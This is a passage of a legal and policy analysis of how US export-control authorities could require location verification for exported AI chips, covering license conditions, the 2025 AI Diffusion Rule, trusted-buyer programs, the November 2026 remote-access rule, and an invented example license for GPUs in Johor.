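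According to the same document, licenses issued before December 2014 often included a sentence forbidding resale or transfer without permission. BIS stopped routinely including it because it was redundant, since a license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. A license to sell GPUs to a company in Johor therefore already forbids sending them to Shenzhen, even if it never mentions China. A location condition would add a duty to show that the GPUs have not gone there.

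BIS would also need a condition to tie the chips to one building, because part 750 lets a buyer change its address within the same country without a new license or notice to BIS.

Once BIS issues the license, the exporter usually becomes the licensee and is responsible for all the license's terms, except those directed at someone else. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and the license can also require the exporter to collect a signed acknowledgment from each of them. For a location condition, the data center operator's signature would be useful because it would prevent the operator from claiming later that it hadn't been told about the weekly checks.

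### What happens after a breach

BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license, in whole or in part, without notice. If a shipment is already on its way, BIS may order it returned or unloaded at a port along the route. The threat of revocation is therefore strong while a buyer is still waiting for most of its chips, but weak once it has them all. For chips already delivered, BIS relies mainly on administrative and criminal penalties and on refusing future licenses.

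False statements have a harsher consequence. If an applicant misrepresents or conceals a material fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, so every shipment under it was unlicensed. An exporter who named a data center in Johor while knowing that the GPUs would go elsewhere would lose the license's protection even if the license had no location condition.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

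BIS's most detailed recent terms for AI chip licenses are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. It covers Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, BIS presumed that it would deny licenses to send such chips to China or Macau. Under the new rule, it considers each application on its merits if the exporter certifies, with supporting information, that:

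- There is enough supply in the United States, so the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- The total TPP of that model exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send up to half a million to China.
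- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no prohibited party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must describe the screening and list any intended remote users tied to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- The buyer has physical security, which the exporter must describe.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test every shipment there before export, to confirm that the chips perform as described. The laboratory may test a representative sample.

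None of these terms requires anyone to show where the chips are after delivery. The laboratory sees them only before they leave, and a description of a building's locks and guards does not show that the GPUs are still inside. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate," which could include a visit to the data center, but this does not oblige the buyer to keep its chips responding to a server.

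The rule is still a useful precedent, because some of its terms govern what the buyer does long after the chips arrive. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not disclosed in the license. If BIS can make a license depend on what happens to a model trained on a chip, it can surely make one depend on where the chip is. One weakness of the precedent is that exporters had little reason to challenge these terms in court, because the rule gave them a chance at sales that BIS had been refusing.

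### What the licenses themselves required

The rule governs license applications, and BIS can add further conditions to each license. BIS does not normally publish licenses, so the evidence about those conditions comes from press reports.

In early February 2026, nearly two months after President Trump approved the sales, The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* cited a Financial Times report that Chinese customers were not ordering H200s until they knew what conditions to expect. A person familiar with the matter soon told Reuters that the government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buy the chips, but that Nvidia had not accepted the proposed terms. The draft requirement to screen customers was one point of disagreement. Nvidia replied that screening was not the issue and that it could not accept or reject conditions alone, because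 its customers would have to comply with them. It also argued that impractical conditions would push buyers to foreign suppliers.

At a hearing on February 10, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia "must live with" the license terms for the sales, Alper and Lawder report in *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*. He called the terms "very detailed" and said that Commerce had worked them out with the State Department. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to the President.

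Lutnick's remark is consistent with the law, since BIS can set the terms of a license and an exporter that dislikes them can only decline to sell. But Nvidia identified a practical limit in its reply. A location condition works only if the buyer agrees to it, and a buyer who refuses gets no chips, which may or may not be what the government wants.

Nvidia and some of its buyers eventually reached terms. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending October 25, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

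No published account of the US licenses mentions a requirement to verify the chips' location. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports the closest thing to one, a rule that most of each Chinese company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. That rule seems to come from Beijing, which has been limiting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

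A New York Times investigation suggests that the American license terms may have a gap. Reporters visited the registered address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that the administration had approved to build Nvidia's chips into AI computers, and found an empty shell with wires hanging where the lights should be (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of the report). Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarizes the investigation and quotes Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, who doubts that Commerce or Nvidia is doing enough to ensure that buyers follow the license terms.

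An empty office does not prove that chips were diverted, or even that New Matrix received any. A pre-license visit might have raised the same questions without new technology. Because a server builder like New Matrix passes its chips on, a location condition would have to cover the data center where they end up as well as the first delivery.

### The ban on fees and the government's 25% share

Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of the revenue in return for permission to sell H200s to China. ECRA made this money awkward to collect because it bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)).

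The government could argue that a share of sales is not a fee for considering an application, because the exporter owes nothing until it has a license and a customer. That reading is possible but risky. If BIS would approve the application only after the exporter promised to pay, the payment looks closely connected with its consideration. (The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on the shipment itself would have raised a different problem.)

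TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule relaxes the policy only for exports "from the United States" and keeps the presumption of denial for chips coming from elsewhere. Instead of going directly to China, the chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff on the import. Reuters reported that many people saw the testing requirement as a way to collect the money. The fee ban probably helps explain this detour, although the tests also have a purpose of their own.

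Under the arrangement, the exporter may pay the independent laboratory directly. BIS could likewise require the exporter to hire an independent company to verify the chips' location, which would fund the checks without a government fee.

### An invented example: 8,000 chips in Johor

The license in this example is invented. Suppose that Nvidia applies to sell 8,000 of its Blackwell GPUs, which can produce signed location reports, to a Malaysian cloud company with a data center in Johor. The order will arrive in four shipments of 2,000. BIS approves it with the following condition:

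1. The operator will keep the GPUs at the address on the license and will ask BIS before moving any of them, even within Malaysia.
2. Before each shipment, Nvidia will give BIS and an independent verifier the serial number of every GPU and the data needed to recognize its signature.
3. Until the operator installs a GPU, it will store it at the same address. An inspector will count the stored GPUs every month.
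4. Once a week, at a time the operator cannot predict, the verifier will send a challenge from Singapore to every installed GPU. A GPU passes if its signed reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to rule out China.
5. Every month, the verifier will report to BIS how many GPUs passed, which ones did not, and the operator's explanation for each failure.
6. If a GPU fails two weekly checks in a row, the operator will have 14 days to show it to the inspector or prove what happened to it. If the operator does neither, it violates the license, and the verifier will tell BIS immediately.
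7. Nvidia will not send the next shipment until 95% of the previous one has passed a check. It will stop all shipments if the operator cannot account for more than 40 GPUs.
8. These duties will last for five years after each GPU's installation, or until BIS approves its disposal.

The sixth term matters most because it makes failing to account for a GPU the violation, not failing to reply. In a data center of this size, some machines are always broken or under repair. If 1% of the GPUs were offline in an ordinary week, 80 would miss their check. If each missed reply counted as a violation, an honest operator would be in breach within days, and few buyers would accept such a license. Under the sixth term, the operator can account for a broken GPU by showing it to the inspector, which a smuggler could not do with a GPU that is in Shenzhen.

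Suppose instead that the operator sends 500 installed GPUs to China the day after a check. The GPUs miss the next check six days later and another a week after that, and the 14 days then run out. BIS learns within about four weeks that the operator cannot account for 500 GPUs, whereas with a yearly audit it might take eleven months. The condition would not bring the 500 back, but the order arrives in parts so that BIS can stop any later shipments. A shell company set up to disappear could take at most 2,000 GPUs, since it would have to pass checks on the first shipment to get the rest.

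Inspections cover chips that cannot respond to location pings. In November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. None of them could have responded while crated. A license that relied on pings alone would have treated them all as missing or, if its requirements began only at installation, would not have covered them.

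BIS would also have to choose the verifier. Nvidia could do the work with its Fleet Intelligence software, but the company has a commercial interest in finding that its customers are following the rules. BIS could instead apply the standard it set in January for testing laboratories. Each laboratory must be an American company with no stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason.

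The condition specifies who must do what because part 750 makes the licensee responsible for every term not directed at someone else. Nvidia controls its own shipments, so it can fairly be held responsible for the seventh term. It cannot stop someone in Johor from unplugging a rack, so its lawyers would want the first, third and sixth terms to name the operator. The limit is five years because licenses generally last four, and the operator might otherwise argue that its duties ended when the license expired.

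### What a condition cannot reach

BIS can attach a location condition to a sale's license only if the sale requires one. The Johor sale does only because BIS extended the license requirement to Malaysia in November 2026, but the extension excluded buyers with US headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An American cloud company with a data center nearby could receive the same GPUs without a license or a location condition, although the exporter would have to report the sale.

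If a company in Johor lawfully bought chips without a license, BIS could require location checks as a license condition only when a later transaction needed a license, such as a resale to another company or a shipment to another country.

If the earlier sale did have a license, BIS can revise it without notice. Adding a location condition would be straightforward for shipments that have not yet left, but more doubtful for chips that arrived two years ago. The power to revise licenses has no explicit exception for completed shipments, but the owner could object that it had accepted the chips on other terms and had already done everything the license required.

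BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies makes an allowance for chips already in data centers, but only "until further notice," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. That wording leaves BIS room to change its position, but it does not establish that BIS could lawfully do so for every chip.

BIS could indirectly reach chips already sold by approving a buyer's new order on condition that the buyer verifies the location of its existing chips as well. Part 750 supports such a condition because it directs BIS to consider the reliability of each party to a sale, and a buyer that cannot account for its last 5,000 GPUs may not be a reliable recipient of more.

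Finally, a condition can end before the chips wear out. Under part 750, license conditions stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the chips become eligible for a license exception or no longer need a license. If BIS lifted the license requirement for Malaysia next year, the operator in Johor could stop answering the weekly challenge, even if the license required it to answer for five years. It would still be liable for earlier violations. If the chips instead became eligible for a license exception, the operator would have to keep verifying their location only if the terms of the exception required it.

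## License exceptions and trusted-buyer programs that depend on location checks

BIS can also make location checks voluntary by offering easier access to chips to buyers who accept them. It can do this through a license exception or through validated end user status, which is advance approval for a buyer that BIS trusts. BIS came closest to making such an offer in a January 2025 rule, which it abandoned four months later.

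### The trusted-buyer program of October 2024

BIS has approved trusted buyers in China through its Validated End User program since at least 2007, including local operations of Applied Materials, Boeing and Intel. In October 2024, it opened the program to data centers in any country outside Country Group D:5 where advanced AI chips needed a license (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, Federal Register, 2024).

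An applicant had to describe its security, network and compliance program, and normally had to name its current and potential customers. BIS reviewed the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The four agencies also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. BIS expected about ten applications.

An approved data center could receive chips without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep them at approved sites, allow inspections by US officials, and report twice a year on which chips it held, how it used them and who its customers were. BIS could suspend or revoke its approval.

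These checks are slow. The report for the second half of the year is due on January 15, so an operator in Johor that sent 500 GPUs to China in early July could go six months without having to account for them. Even then, BIS would have only the operator's word unless it sent an inspector.

BIS could have asked for ping-based verification in 2024 without changing the rule, but it did not. It grants validated status in a letter that can include conditions "tailored to the national security and foreign policy risks presented." Under ECRA, BIS could require a location check in that letter, just as it could in a license.

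### What the AI Diffusion Rule asked of buyers

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with an exception for most buyers based in 18 allied countries. Buyers in other countries, except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, had several ways to get the chips.

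BIS also split the data center program into Universal and National status. Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could seek Universal status, which let them build in many countries. National status was open to a wider range of companies but covered one country at a time and required an arrangement between that country's government and the United States.

A company seeking National status had to give an overview of its ability to verify that its chips "have not been moved from the specific country authorized," according to the rule's text as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS gave the example of a company knowing this "from the ping times to nearby secure servers." The company had to send the overview to BIS's Office of Exporter Services with its application, before it could receive any chips under the program.

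Tao Burga's memo for rebuilding.tech described the ability to verify location as a condition of National status. The text is less strict. BIS asked for an overview and did not set a maximum reply time, a share of chips that had to respond, or a schedule of checks. It gave pings only as an example, so an applicant could have proposed audits instead. An applicant with no way to verify location would presumably have had a weak case, but BIS did not state in this item that it would reject such an applicant.

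The overview would still have had some legal force after approval. BIS treats the information in an application for validated status as a continuing representation, and the company must promptly report any material change. An operator that had described weekly pings and then switched them off would have had to tell BIS. BIS could also add requirements for National applicants based on the risks of their location, so it could have made the pings mandatory. It had less freedom with Universal applicants, because the ping question did not apply to them and BIS promised not to add requirements beyond its published guidelines when first approving them.

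The question was also hard to answer because it concerned chips leaving the approved country rather than entering China. Pings from Singapore can show that a GPU in Johor is not in China, but they are too imprecise to show that it is still in Malaysia. The operator would have needed inspections or inventories as well.

BIS's guidelines already required some of this. Every February and August, a company with either status had to report how many advanced chips it had in each facility and any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It also had to keep records for five years, cooperate with audits, and install mechanisms to detect tampering.

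In return, approved companies could buy far more chips. The table converts the rule's limits into H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

| Route for a buyer outside the 18 allies | Approximate limit | Main check on where the chips went |
|---|---|---|
| License exception for small orders | 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | A signed promise not to transfer them to prohibited users |
| Individual license | 50,000 per country for 2025–2027, shared by all buyers | Any conditions in the license |
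| National status | 40,000 per company per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | The overview described above, half-yearly counts and audits |

A government that gave the United States assurances could get up to twice the country limit. Chips for companies with National status did not count toward the limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A cloud company planning a large data center in Malaysia therefore had a strong reason to seek the status and accept the checks.

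A smuggler could use the exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance (LPP), which let a newly founded company receive 1,700 H100s a year by signing a statement. The exporter had to send BIS the statement and give advance notice of any shipment of about 200 H100s or more, but nobody had to verify the chips' location after delivery. BIS had asked about location checks for large, well-documented buyers but not for LPP, the route a shell company was most likely to use.

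### What survived the rescission

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet some of its security standards. On May 13, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The administration objected, among other things, that the rule had harmed diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries "second-tier status," which is a policy objection and doesn't cast doubt on BIS's power to ask about pings.

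BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule. It had at first planned to rescind only parts of the rule and write a simpler framework, and it sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in 2026 that the rule was still in the EAR, and Holland & Knight warned exporters not to treat non-enforcement as a blanket safe harbor.

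BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that extended the license requirement to Malaysia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced," so the ping question probably never decided an application. The question is still good evidence that BIS thought it could ask, but it does not show what answer BIS would have accepted or whether the answers would have been reliable.

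The October 2024 data center program is probably still in effect. BIS created it in a separate rule, so removing the 2025 amendments should return it to its original form, without the ping question. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention ending the program. But the rule amends part 748 of the EAR, which contains the program, and BIS may have made other changes there.

If the program survives, a Malaysian cloud company could apply for validated status instead of a license for each shipment. BIS could require weekly location checks in the approval letter, much like the condition in the hypothetical Johor license.

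Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also kept one license exception from the Diffusion Rule, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). It covers chips that go to private companies for development, production or storage before reaching their final customers. Under the 2025 text, an exporter that uses ACM must be able to count the chips that enter and leave each facility, and must update its records of them at least every six months. This is a simple form of location verification. It relies on companies' own records, which a dishonest company could falsify, but it is a useful precedent because the duty continues after the chips arrive.

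### Burga's proposal for a two-level cap

In his 2025 memo, Burga proposed that BIS close the gap in LPP by cutting the yearly limit from 1,700 H100-equivalents per firm to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion. Chips with a new "High Security" certification would keep the old limit. His list included Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, India and the Philippines, along with two groups of countries that BIS already treated as risky.

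The chipmaker would apply for the certification, and BIS would grant it for a whole chip model. For National status, by contrast, the buyer had to explain how it would verify location. A buyer can run a ping server or hire an auditor, but it cannot redesign Nvidia's GPU, so Burga wanted to reward the chipmaker.

Under the draft text in rebuilding.tech's memo, a chip could qualify in either of two ways:

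- From 60 days after publication, it could let the exporter and BIS verify regularly, for example every month, that it had not moved to a forbidden destination. The draft again gives ping times as an example. It asks chipmakers to concentrate on avoiding cases where a chip appears to be in a permitted place but is not.
- From ten months after publication, it could become much less useful for forbidden purposes, for example by slowing down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.

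In both cases, the feature would have to resist or reveal tampering and be expensive to defeat, for example because an attacker would have to break each chip separately. A chipmaker could therefore earn the certification without offering location verification. Burga wanted BIS to set the security goals and let companies choose how to meet them, since precise standards are hard to write for technology that doesn't exist yet.

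He also wanted companies to bear the burden of proof, because BIS lacked the staff and money to test every design itself. Companies could hire independent evaluators, pay outsiders to find flaws, or introduce the feature gradually. If someone later defeated the feature, the exporter would have to tell BIS immediately, and BIS could revoke the certification.

The lower cap would make smuggling more laborious but not expensive. To collect 10,000 uncertified H100s in a year, a smuggler would need 50 shell companies instead of six. Burga wrote that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, 50 would cost $150,000, while the H100s would be worth $250 million at his price. Detection would be a larger obstacle, because 50 new companies ordering exactly 200 GPUs each would look strange to anyone comparing the orders. BIS or the exporter would have to notice the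 pattern, since the cap applies to companies under common ownership only if someone discovers who owns them.

His strongest argument was that BIS would risk little if the technology failed. If smugglers found a way to fake the location of certified chips, they could buy up to 1,700 per firm, which was already the limit without certification. The proposal would tighten the rules only for uncertified chips, so controls could not end up weaker than before.

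### The encryption precedent

Burga also cited a 2016 rule known as the encryption carve-out. BIS exempted certain sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it strongly enough. An American engineering firm that met the standard could then more easily store controlled technical drawings with a cloud provider abroad.

BIS offered companies fewer restrictions if they encrypted their data, and according to Burga the offer worked. Consultants advised clients to meet the encryption standard, cloud companies advertised services that complied with it, and the State Department later adopted a similar exemption in its separate rules for military exports. The BIS exemption is a good precedent for the legal design because it made an export restriction depend on a security feature and let companies decide whether the feature was worth its cost.

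The encryption example is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for chips. An engineering firm that encrypts its drawings wants to keep strangers out, as the government does, but a smuggler who owns a GPU wants the location check to fail and has the machine in his own building. Strong encryption can also stop a thief from reading stolen data, while a location check only helps BIS notice that a chip may be missing.

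### What BIS would have to write now

BIS created LPP in the Diffusion Rule and almost certainly eliminated it along with that rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed a number of the license exceptions but kept ACM. BIS could still adopt Burga's idea, but it would need to write a new exception because there is no longer a cap to amend.

The new exception would also be riskier than his original proposal. In 2025, a Malaysian company could have received 1,700 uncertified H100s a year under LPP, but now it generally needs a license. An exception for location-verified chips would therefore loosen the controls, and if the verification failed, smugglers could get chips that the present rules might have kept from them. BIS could limit the damage by starting with a low cap, perhaps 200 chips per buyer, and raising it for buyers whose chips kept responding to location checks.

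BIS would also have to decide who is responsible after delivery. An exporter such as Nvidia normally wants to know on the day of shipment that it has met the terms of an exception, and would not want BIS to treat that shipment as illegal because the buyer stopped answering pings a year later. BIS could build on the Diffusion Rule's exception for allied countries, which required the exporter to get a signed certification before the first shipment in which the buyer agreed to restrictions on later transfers. BIS could add a promise to keep the chips responding and to explain any failures. The exporter would be responsible for obtaining the certification and reporting what it learned, and the buyer would be responsible for keeping the promise.

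### Buyers who decline the offer

The legal case for this approach is strong, mainly because companies would accept the checks voluntarily. Under the 2024 rule, a company that BIS turns down for validated status faces no new license requirement and can still apply for ordinary licenses. Such a company would struggle to argue that BIS had forced it to track its chips. Nvidia could not easily object to a product standard either, since it could keep selling GPUs without the feature to anyone with a license.

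That argument weakens as the alternative to verification gets worse. If BIS approved verified chips automatically and refused nearly every license for the rest, Nvidia would have little choice. BIS could reply that it may refuse those licenses anyway, which is a good reply if it has reasons other than wanting location verification. Burga's two-level cap would have raised the same issue in a milder form, because companies that already shipped more than 200 uncertified chips to a buyer would have been worse off.

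The incentive also exists only where BIS restricts sales. After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement, a data center in Poland gained nothing by verifying its chips. American cloud companies in Malaysia already need no license, so they have no reason to seek a new exception. They may be less likely to smuggle chips, but a thief or a dishonest employee could still take some, and BIS would have no location reports showing that the chips had moved.

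A license exception would motivate chipmakers only if they expected it to last. Burga expected some security features to need years of research, but BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule less than four months after publishing it. A chipmaker that had started designing a GPU to qualify for one of the rule's exceptions would have lost that exception long before the chip was ready, and would probably be more cautious the next time.

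The main weakness is that smugglers can also decline the location checks. Honest operators accept them to get more chips, but a shell company will use whichever route doesn't require them. BIS can reduce this problem by keeping the unverified routes narrow, as Burga proposed with his cap of 200, and by investigating companies that turn down an easy approval and then place many small orders. But as long as some chips can be sold without verification, BIS will have the least information about the buyers who are most likely to divert them.

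## Location checks in a rule that applies to all exporters

BIS could close the unverified routes by requiring location checks. A general rule could prohibit anyone from shipping an advanced AI chip abroad, or to certain countries, without a way to show its location afterwards. The requirement would apply to a shell company buying 200 GPUs as well as to a cloud company buying 20,000.

To make such a rule, BIS would publish amendments to the EAR in the Federal Register. It usually doesn't have to ask for public comment first, because ECRA exempts it from most of the rulemaking procedure that other agencies must follow. It often uses an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comment afterwards. The interim final rule it issued for AI chips in November 2026 shows how much BIS can do this way, and how quickly.

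### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, and the rule took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it. It amends ten parts of the EAR. Morrison Foerster reports that the public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after companies had to start complying, and that some shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence," or SI, where older rules have "Artificial Intelligence," because an executive order changed the government's term. The chips are still those under 3A090 and 4A090.)

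*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Other parts of the government may therefore decide whether BIS uses any legal power it has over location checks.

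The main addition is § 744.24, a control on data centers that sell computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone who knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers needs a license to export, reexport or transfer them anywhere in the world. The customers covered are companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

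"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 758 H100s. A data center in Johor could rent 700 of them to a company from Shenzhen without triggering the control, but not 800. Splitting the 800 between two buildings would still trigger it if the buildings share work as one system, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. BIS reviews license applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies.

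The control also applies long after the first sale. Suppose an operator in Johor buys 2,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The chips would not move, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator would need a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale. A company that bought the data center out of bankruptcy, for example, would also need a license.

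BIS did this without a new statute and despite its earlier position. In a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover providing computing power through the cloud, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. BIS controls the shipment or transfer of the chip, and whether a license is needed depends on what the recipient will do with the chip.

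It could write a location rule in the same way, by controlling the transfer of GPUs whose location nobody can check.

The precedent is limited, however, because a company needs a license under § 744.24 only when something happens, such as a shipment, a resale or a change of use. A requirement to verify chips' location would have to apply even to an owner who only keeps running the same chips for the same customers.

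BIS came closest to that with data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Without one, they risk "future export restrictions," which would affect their next order rather than fine them for the present use. BIS may have chosen that wording because its power over continued use is doubtful. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects "contestable."

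The rule's other large change is to require a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The requirement does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or US parent, as long as the exporter reports the sale.

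BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or tighter export controls. Host governments have reason to take such threats seriously. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that on November 24, Malaysia urged its data centers to cut links with seven companies on a US trade blacklist, including Megaspeed and two Malaysian firms.

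### Location in the November rule

Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor its press release mentions location verification. The summary describes license requirements, reports by exporters and "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls the customer. It doesn't establish whether the rule requires location checks, invites them or reflects a decision against requiring them, because a summary of changes to ten parts of the EAR can easily omit such a detail. The instructions for reporting sales to American companies are also separate from the summary, and BIS warns on its website that they may change.

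Location checks would be of little use for the new data center control, because it depends on who is renting the chips. They would be more useful for the five-country license requirement, which is meant to stop chips from being physically moved on to China.

### A license requirement that verification removes

The strongest general rule would require a license to export any advanced chip but exempt chips whose location someone can check. Unlike an exception to the current controls, this rule would affect sales that now need no license, such as a shipment to Poland.

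BIS already uses a similar rule design for chip factories. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made a key component of Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei had been under a US export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products, according to a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). Until then, a customer could lie about a chip's specifications and final user to get a restricted chip made.

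BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). A factory must now presume that any chip made with a 14/16-nanometer or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless one of several exceptions applies. The presumption applies even if BIS has not caught the customer lying. In November 2026, BIS kept the presumption but reduced the number of ways to overcome it.

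A location rule could likewise presume that a chip is at risk of diversion until the exporter shows otherwise. A hypothetical version reads: "A license is required to export, reexport or transfer these chips to any destination, unless the chips can return signed location reports and the recipient has agreed in writing to keep them responding."

The rule would bind everyone who ships or resells the chips, including Nvidia, a server builder in Taiwan and a distributor in Kuala Lumpur. Anyone who shipped an unverifiable chip without a license would violate the EAR, even if the chip went to the destination listed in the paperwork. The penalties for unlicensed exports can be severe. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to a Chinese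 company. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The company also agreed to audit its compliance program and certify the results to BIS each year.

Without the recipient's promise in the invented text, the rule would require only that chips *can* report their location. Nvidia would satisfy it on the day of shipment, and the buyer could switch the feature off the next morning without breaking any rule. BIS should also state explicitly that a buyer who breaks the promise violates the EAR. Otherwise the buyer could argue that it had only broken a contract with its supplier.

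The main drawback is the number of licenses the rule would require. Every resale of older H100s without signed reports, even from Poland to Germany, would need BIS's approval. BIS could avoid most of these licenses by accepting audits for older chips, or by applying the rule only to models released after a certain date.

Commerce would also have to decide how a worldwide rule would affect approvals it has already given. In July 2026, it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a license. The rule would either exempt them or take back part of that approval four or five months after Commerce gave it.

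A narrower version would apply only to the five countries and any that Commerce later adds. BIS could lift the license requirement there for verifiable chips, but this would loosen the present controls and carry the same risks as any new exception for verified chips. The advantage is that the same terms could apply automatically to each added country, so BIS would not need to write a new location rule when smugglers move to another country.

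### A term for American companies abroad

BIS could start with a smaller change to the exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters. The exporter must already report a sale to an American cloud company in Johor, so BIS could also ask, for example, for confirmation a month after installation that the GPUs are at the reported address, followed by an update every six months.

The requirement would legally bind the exporter, reexporter or transferor, who must already report under the present exclusion. Nvidia would have to get the location data from its customer, probably through the sales contract. To hold the cloud company itself responsible, BIS would have to write a duty for the company into the rule.

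The penalty for missing a report could be disproportionate. If the reports are a condition of the exclusion, a missing one might mean that the exclusion never applied and the whole shipment was unlicensed. For a sale of 20,000 GPUs worth $500 million, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. A sensible lawyer would not want a client to run that risk over a late report. BIS could make the first report a condition of the exclusion and treat later ones as a separate duty with smaller penalties.

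BIS might be able to add a location question quickly by changing the reporting instructions on its website. What it could require this way would depend on the rule that authorizes those instructions. Asking for an installation address looks like a detail of the report, but requiring a weekly ping is a new obligation that BIS would be safer putting in the EAR.

This term would apply in only five countries and to the buyers least likely to smuggle chips, but it would still be useful as a trial. The trade associations want large-scale tests before any mandate, and American cloud companies could supply tens of thousands of GPUs in ordinary commercial use for those tests. BIS would learn how many GPUs miss a check for innocent reasons, which it needs to know before it treats a missed check elsewhere as suspicious.

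### A duty to report and keep records

BIS could also leave license requirements unchanged and require everyone who exports or holds advanced chips to report the chips' locations. Part 743 of the EAR covers special reports and part 762 covers records, and the November rule amended both. A new provision could require the holder to report each chip's serial number and address within 30 days of installation, describe how it checked both, and repeat the report every six months. The holder would keep the supporting evidence, such as signed location reports or an auditor's count, for five years.

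This has the widest reach of the options for a general rule. It would cover a data center in Poland that needs no license and one in Johor that bought its chips two years ago, because BIS's power to demand information doesn't depend on a new transfer. It is also the easiest to defend under ECRA, as long as BIS lets chip holders choose how to verify location, for example by hiring an auditor for older GPUs.

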